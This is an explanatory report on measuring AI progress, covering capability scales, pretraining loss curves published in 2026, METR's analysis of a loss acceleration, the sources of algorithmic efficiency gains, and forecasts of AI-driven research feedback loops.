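Two models can be compared even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they were given. The scale needs a fixed point, so the study sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense in reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4, from March 2023, is rated 1.60, so the formula predicts a WinoGrande score of 83 percent. GPT-5, set to reason at length, is rated 2.65, for a predicted score of 93 percent. This seemingly small difference in WinoGrande scores corresponds to more than a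 full unit on the common scale.

The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The study relates these units to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. By that relation, task length doubles every 4.1 months, with an interval of 3.4 to 5.0 months that reflects uncertainty about the yearly gain but not about the relation itself. If the trend continues to October 2028, the study projects that models will complete tasks that take people 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

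This progress reflects both more computing and better algorithms. To isolate the effect of the algorithms, researchers have to return to the fixed-performance method and compare the computing used to train models with the same score. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 1.66, slightly above the original GPT-4. If OpenAI had published the FLOP used to train each model, dividing GPT-4's figure by GPT-4o mini's would show the reduction in computing. For the models with usable data, Ho and colleagues found efficiency gains that were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The gains may be higher partly because benchmarks capture improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

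A single number for capability is a simplification, as acknowledged in the study. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on a test that involves images, while some of Google's showed the opposite pattern. The newest benchmarks are also hard to place, because almost every model does badly on them. Neither problem is likely to overturn the long-run trend, but both make the capability estimate for a single new model uncertain, and a sudden change in the trend would first appear in new models.

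### What pretraining loss measures

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of successive models, which outsiders had rarely seen. During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that log-perplexity, the name on OpenAI's chart, is the same quantity.

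Suppose a model predicts a line of code three tokens long.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.77 |

The loss is 0.77. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 2.15, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text, because the writer could often have continued in more than one way.

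On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that pretraining produces the underlying intelligence that other methods use, and proposes loss as a measure that companies could share when setting safety limits. The losses in the table are from the announcement, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other columns are derived from them.

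| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% |

These small differences add up over a passage. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is a reduction of 0.15 per token, or 15 over 100 tokens. Since *e*<sup>15</sup> is about 3.3 million, the newer model assigns the correct 100-token passage a probability about 3.3 million times as high as GPT-4 did.

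### A break in early 2026?

Two days after OpenAI released its record, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data. In the best fit, the lines met in February 2026. Loss declined by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fit excluded an unreleased OpenAI model that also appears on the chart.

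The factor of seven depends on the choice of fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's updated range as four to ten times. The first line also fits the early years poorly. It falls by only about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, less than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which OpenAI released within a few months of each other. After that early drop, the record is nearly flat. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier, and that the decline resumed with GPT-5.3.

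Part of this flat stretch may come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole curve's shape is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

thezvi also mentions a more specific concern, about the way models divide text into tokens. OpenAI changed its method with GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for that. If a new method cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to guess. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, a total of 900. If the new method cuts it into 950 tokens and the model predicts the program exactly as well as before, the total is still 900, but the average rises to 0.95. That increase would cancel two years of progress at METR's early rate. OpenAI could remove the doubt by reporting loss per character instead of per token.

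An error of this kind would hide progress before 2026, but it would not produce the steep fall that came later unless OpenAI changed the method again. If it had hidden an improvement of 0.05, the early decline would have been roughly 0.12 in total instead of 0.07, or 0.037 a year. Loss would then have fallen about four times as fast in 2026 as before, which is a smaller acceleration but still a large one.

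Anthropic's loss curve gives some independent support. The company's co-founder and chief science officer published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in response to Pachocki's curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly. Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not their levels.

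### Better algorithms or more computing?

Even a perfect measurement of loss would not show how fast algorithms are improving. In the simplified equation used for the 2024 estimate, loss depends only on effective compute, *g*<sup>*t*</sup> × *C*, so tripling the compute has the same effect as tripling the algorithms' efficiency.

The same point on the chart can result from different combinations of more computing and better algorithms. In an example with invented numbers, the irreducible part of the loss, *E*, is 0.50 and the exponent *a* is 0.1. To lower its loss from 0.90 to 0.80, a company has to reduce the part above *E* from 0.40 to 0.30, which takes (0.40/0.30)<sup>10</sup>, or about 18, times as much effective compute. The company could use 18 times as much computing with the old algorithms, 6 times as much with algorithms three times as efficient, or the same amount with algorithms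 18 times as efficient.

The result also depends on *E*, which nobody knows exactly. If *E* were 0.70, the same fall of 0.10 would halve the part of the loss above *E*, from 0.20 to 0.10, and the company would need 1,024 times as much effective compute to achieve it. The seven-fold acceleration in METR's fit is therefore an acceleration in how fast loss falls, and cannot be translated into a seven-fold acceleration in algorithmic progress.

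Steady growth in effective compute would not produce an acceleration. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, in line with recent rates of spending, price-performance and algorithmic progress, and *a* is 0.1, the part above *E* shrinks by 24 percent each year. Starting from 0.40, it falls by 0.10 in the first year and 0.07 in the second. A steeper fall means something changed in 2026 in OpenAI's algorithms, its data or the amount of computing it used.

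OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, is an example of the second possibility. According to thezvi, it had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5, and its loss differed greatly from that of models released around the same time, most likely because of its size. Raschka would like to see the chart redrawn with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would make it possible to apply the fixed-performance method. Because the test consists of code, adding more code to the training data could also lower the loss without saving any computing.

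In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a simple explanation of the break. gw notes that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research arriving at once. If so, OpenAI solved its problems with large training runs, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing power that it had previously been unable to use. gw regards this as the default explanation. It fits the dates and the contrast with Anthropic, whose loss had no comparable plateau to make up for.

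If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide than either of METR's slopes. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model in the autumn of 2026, loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, would take around 20 months at that rate, but five at the rate METR found for 2026. It is unclear from the published losses which rate is more realistic, because the fast period contains less than a year of data.

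Researchers can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better hardware by keeping the hardware fixed. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a set loss in the least time on eight H100 chips. According to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, which summarises a METR note, the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. That is a 31-fold gain, or a halving every 4.4 months. Some of the gain comes from keeping the chips busier, which saves time but doesn't reduce the FLOP used.

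The contest is a poor stand-in for training large models. The model has only 124 million weights, and methods that help at that size may not help at a much larger one. Participants also tune everything to one small task, and the record includes only the ideas that worked. The speedrun is best treated as a measure of how quickly determined people, and lately AI agents, can improve a method when each test takes minutes. METR studied it partly to see how much the agents had contributed to the progress.

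### Progress that loss does not show

Some improvements in algorithms do not change pretraining loss. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The two models are 0.74 units apart on the Rosetta Stone scale, which is 16 months of progress for the best models at the average rate. According to Techkoll, Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable because it does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning.

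The Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the Rosetta Stone method to current models, shows no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss, and neither does a similar index from METR. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how much their answers improve when they write longer ones. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, and if it slowed as pretraining sped up, overall capability could have kept rising steadily. The researchers present this only as a hypothesis, and Techkoll points out that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

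In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens outside pretraining, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among those that reason at length before answering, capability at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). The result was about the same for loss on code, web pages or other text. It may not apply to the leading companies' own models, but it suggests that tracking only pretraining loss would miss about half of recent progress in open models.

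## Where AI's efficiency gains come from and whether they can continue

The eight-month halving time that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for language models amounts to an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold over the decade or so to 2023. That gain could have come from many small inventions, a few large ones, or better training data. Forecasters need to know which, because a steady supply of small inventions is easier to extrapolate than one large discovery.

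### Searching for a factor of 22,000

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind this figure. They took a small modern language model with 3.6 million weights, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. An older way of marking each word's position raised the computing needed 1.44-fold, and an older training method raised it 1.67-fold. The largest increase, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its numbers to keep them in a manageable range.

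Multiplying the savings from individual changes overstates the total. Four of the changes should together have cut computing by a factor of 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts do not suit each other.

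They also compared the modern model with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. The modern model is a transformer, which can refer back to earlier tokens directly. At this small scale, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing. Adding published estimates for changes the team did not test, including better data, raises the gain to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

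### Two cost curves that cross

The missing factor could come from inventions that save more computing in larger training runs. To check this, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights. In both cases loss fell towards a floor of about 1.9, and the part above the floor shrank steadily as the training compute *C* grew:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*<sup>−0.067</sup>

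transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*<sup>−0.093</sup>

With little computing, the transformer has the higher loss, because 86.2 is more than 39.7, but its loss falls faster as computing increases. The curves cross where *C*<sup>0.026</sup> equals 86.2/39.7, at about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP. The table's figures come from calculating the transformer's loss with the second equation, then solving the first for the computing an LSTM would need to match it.

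| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Computing an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 7.2 | 10<sup>13</sup> | none |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 4.7 | 1.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 15× |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 3.4 | 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 220× |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.7 | 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,600× |

These gains are approximate because the published exponents are rounded. Gundlach and colleagues' own totals are about 20-fold at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which they take as the 2023 training budget. In the larger total, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data for a factor of 3.7, and everything else combined for a factor of 2.6.

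The factor of 3.7 comes from correcting a mistake in how developers split computing between model size and training text. An influential rule from 2020, called Kaplan scaling, put most additional computing into larger models. For 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, it recommends about 50 billion weights and 43 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla rule, named after a model, replaced it in 2022 and recommends about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens. A developer who follows the newer rule can match the Kaplan-style model with 3.7 times less computing.

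The 3,360-fold total is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930 in an earlier version of the paper. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves fixed at the measured results for 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far less effort finding good settings for large LSTMs than for large transformers. The paper's other main result, that the same two changes account for most of the gain, is more certain because it held in every variant the team tried.

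### Do algorithms still outpace hardware?

Moore's law implies a 32-fold gain in ten years, far less than the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, however, algorithms gained only about 20-fold, less than hardware. On the fitted curves, the two gains are equal at around 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, which an H100 could perform in under two minutes at its peak rate. Algorithms therefore outpace hardware for any large training run, but the size of the lead depends on how much hardware the developer has.

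Scale dependence can make measured efficiency rise even when nobody invents anything. If research had stopped with the modern transformer while training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the gain over an LSTM would still rise by 87 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example using ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of the network for each token. Efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not improve when measured against ordinary transformers, because the newer design saves a constant factor of about two. This apparent progress would end if training compute stopped growing.

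### Better data

The experiments with LSTMs and transformers used the same text throughout, so they did not measure gains from better text. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better text explains most of the improvement. Llama 2 is probably better than the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody wants or tests that skill. Developers have learned to choose text that teaches the skills people want. They also pay for such text, and two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have revenue of about $1 billion.

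Patel and Han (2026) tested this view in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, the datasets drew on the whole web and were filtered by a program trained to pick out text that improves models. Loss on any one dataset would have favoured models trained on similar text, so Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy tests instead.

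Better data reduced the computing needed for the same score 12.0-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two hardly affected each other, and adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the factors multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, and data accounts for two thirds of the doublings in efficiency. This is consistent with the LSTM experiments, because the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and so begins after the largest change in design.

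Patel and Han themselves doubt that the split applies to large models. Useless text does more harm to a small model, which has little capacity, than to a large one, which can absorb almost anything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than training once on a bigger, rougher collection. Leading developers need especially large amounts of text because they train their models for up to 100 times longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so that the finished models are smaller and cheaper to run. Many changes to the recipe were also made to stop large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, not to save FLOP, and a test at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP cannot measure that benefit.

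Part of the gain from data may come from repeating text less often in training. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of Gundlach's team, assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times. A larger collection would have avoided most of that repetition even if the writing were no better. The post's guess is that quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, gave a factor of 2 to 4. It also warns that educational web pages resemble the tests researchers use, which inflates the scores of models trained on them.

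### Differences between developers

If a few companies had much better methods than the rest, an average rate of progress would describe none of them well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to its training compute, release date and developer, and attributed the rest to the individual model. It then converted each effect into the amount of compute that would have raised the score equally.

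| Source of the difference | Equivalent factor in computing |
|---|---|
| Advances shared by all developers, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5 |
| Most efficient major developer compared with small developers | 61 |
| Efficient and inefficient models from the same developer (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41 |
| Growth in the top model's training compute | nearly 5,000 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that computing explains 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. Clever methods matter more for small models. Among major developers, the computing needed to score 15 percent fell by a factor of 50.

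The factor of 5,000 probably exaggerates the role of computing. It comes from comparing GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B, the top model in the data for the first period, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 by then. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would have risen about 13-fold between the midpoints of the first and last periods. The shared 7.5-fold gain would then account for almost half of the combined doublings.

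The factor of 61 is Microsoft's, and it should also be treated with caution. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by bigger models, and Epoch AI points out that the usual count of training compute leaves out those bigger models. Some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency advantage therefore comes from computing done by someone else.

### What the NanoGPT contest adds

Companies rarely publish their methods, but every record in the NanoGPT speedrun comes with its code. METR (2026) sorted the 77 records behind the contest's 31-fold speedup by where each idea came from. Ideas copied directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and new inventions only 1.6-fold. Just one of the first 20 records rested on a new idea, compared with about a third of the later ones. That early idea was Muon, a training method that developers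 of much larger models later adopted.

Most of the 31-fold speedup therefore came from adopting research that already existed. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* averages the improvement over the years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and finds a 1.6-fold gain per year, with data and model size held fixed.

That rate and the 1.9-fold yearly gain from Patel and Han's experiment are useful for a world in which computing grows slowly, because neither includes the benefit of scaling up old inventions. If spending on chips stayed flat, using 1.9-fold instead of the usual threefold yearly efficiency gain would lengthen the doubling time of effective compute from 5.6 months to 8. But both rates come from small models and leave out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's best guess for the gain across all stages of training is about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

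In July 2026, METR (2026) interviewed two of the contest's most successful participants and estimated that each 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail. The cost stayed roughly level while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, whereas in chipmaking each doubling has needed more researchers than the last. But one halving of the record is little evidence of a trend, and METR doubts that the cost will stay level for much longer.

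### Reasons to expect a slowdown

In Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown, the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent of the doublings in efficiency. Another discovery of that size may come next year or not for decades, and past trends are little help in predicting when. Smaller improvements often have a limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that better software can raise the share of a chip's capacity that a program uses, but never above 100 percent.

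Data may also run short. Developers can filter the existing web only so far, and Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can replace it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes another difficulty. Developers have so far improved their data by collecting work from increasingly skilled people. Once models are better than the best experts, nobody can supply better examples, and the models have to produce their own.

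Research on algorithms also uses a great deal of computing. A new algorithm that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small test, so researchers who cannot afford large runs may never discover it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for large experiments as one of the strongest objections to forecasts of runaway progress.

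None of these arguments shows that a slowdown has begun. Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Forethought expects the shortage of human examples to slow each step but not stop progress, since models can learn from tasks with checkable answers or think for longer to produce better examples.

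### AI systems as inventors

AI could also take over part of the research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. In 2025 it made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. Amdahl's law implies that this calculation took up about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent. Tripling efficiency in a year would take about 110 successive improvements of 1 percent.

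METR tested how much AI agents could improve on the NanoGPT record of March 2026. It gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and up to five days to work. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no improvement that held up when measured again. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. The contest's maintainer liked some of the ideas but described most as "fiddling with knobs", meaning small changes to settings that would not help other models.

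METR also calculated the budget at which people would have achieved as much as the agent, which was $3,300 for Opus 4.8. This figure depends heavily on the cost of human work. It would be $120 if people could find a 1 percent improvement for $1,000, and $14,400 if each such improvement cost $10,000.

Newer models do better. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a related contest, in which participants try to reach the target loss in the fewest steps and may change little except the training method. After about 10,000 runs, AI agents needed 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. People later set a record of 2,600. Prime Intellect also compared many models, starting from 3,290 steps. Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent of the gap to that record and the newer Claude Fable 5 closed 82 percent, so METR's results for Opus 4.8 were out of date within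 months. But closing a gap is easier than setting a record if a model has seen the winning methods in training. METR ran into this problem when it started agents from an older NanoGPT record.

These successes had not yet changed the overall pace by the summer of 2026. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running public records of improvements to algorithms, including those for NanoGPT, the chess program Stockfish and Gurobi's optimisation software. None showed a clear acceleration, although software vulnerabilities were being discovered much faster. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and only five NanoGPT records credited AI.

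METR finds this puzzling and offers several explanations. People may have spent far more searching for vulnerabilities, or AI may be worse at this kind of problem. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. Anthropic has limited the help Fable 5 gives with building leading language models, so public contests may understate what the company's own researchers can do with it.

### A feedback loop without more hardware

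Some forecasters expect AI to improve the algorithms that make AI better at research, so that progress speeds up even if the supply of chips hardly grows. In the usual model, the outcome depends on

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before if *r* is above 1, but the process gradually dies out if *r* is below 1. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

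These estimates are too high because an algorithm's gain depends on scale. In the past, developers found an algorithm and then trained ever larger models with it, which increased the measured gain. During a feedback loop, training compute would stay almost constant. Forethought's article on data suggests that algorithmic progress might then be only half as fast. That would halve *r* and "could very plausibly block" the acceleration.

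In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the correction for scale is probably small, because AI companies are likely to compare each model with a recent one. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the new model, which implies a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a model with the new algorithms but only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

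With these invented numbers, the logarithmic growth rate and *r* both fall by about a quarter. Even a modest correction like this can determine whether progress accelerates when *r* is close to 1. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, and progress would not accelerate, while an estimate of 2 would fall to 1.5, and it still would. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the results of such comparisons, which would provide real numbers.
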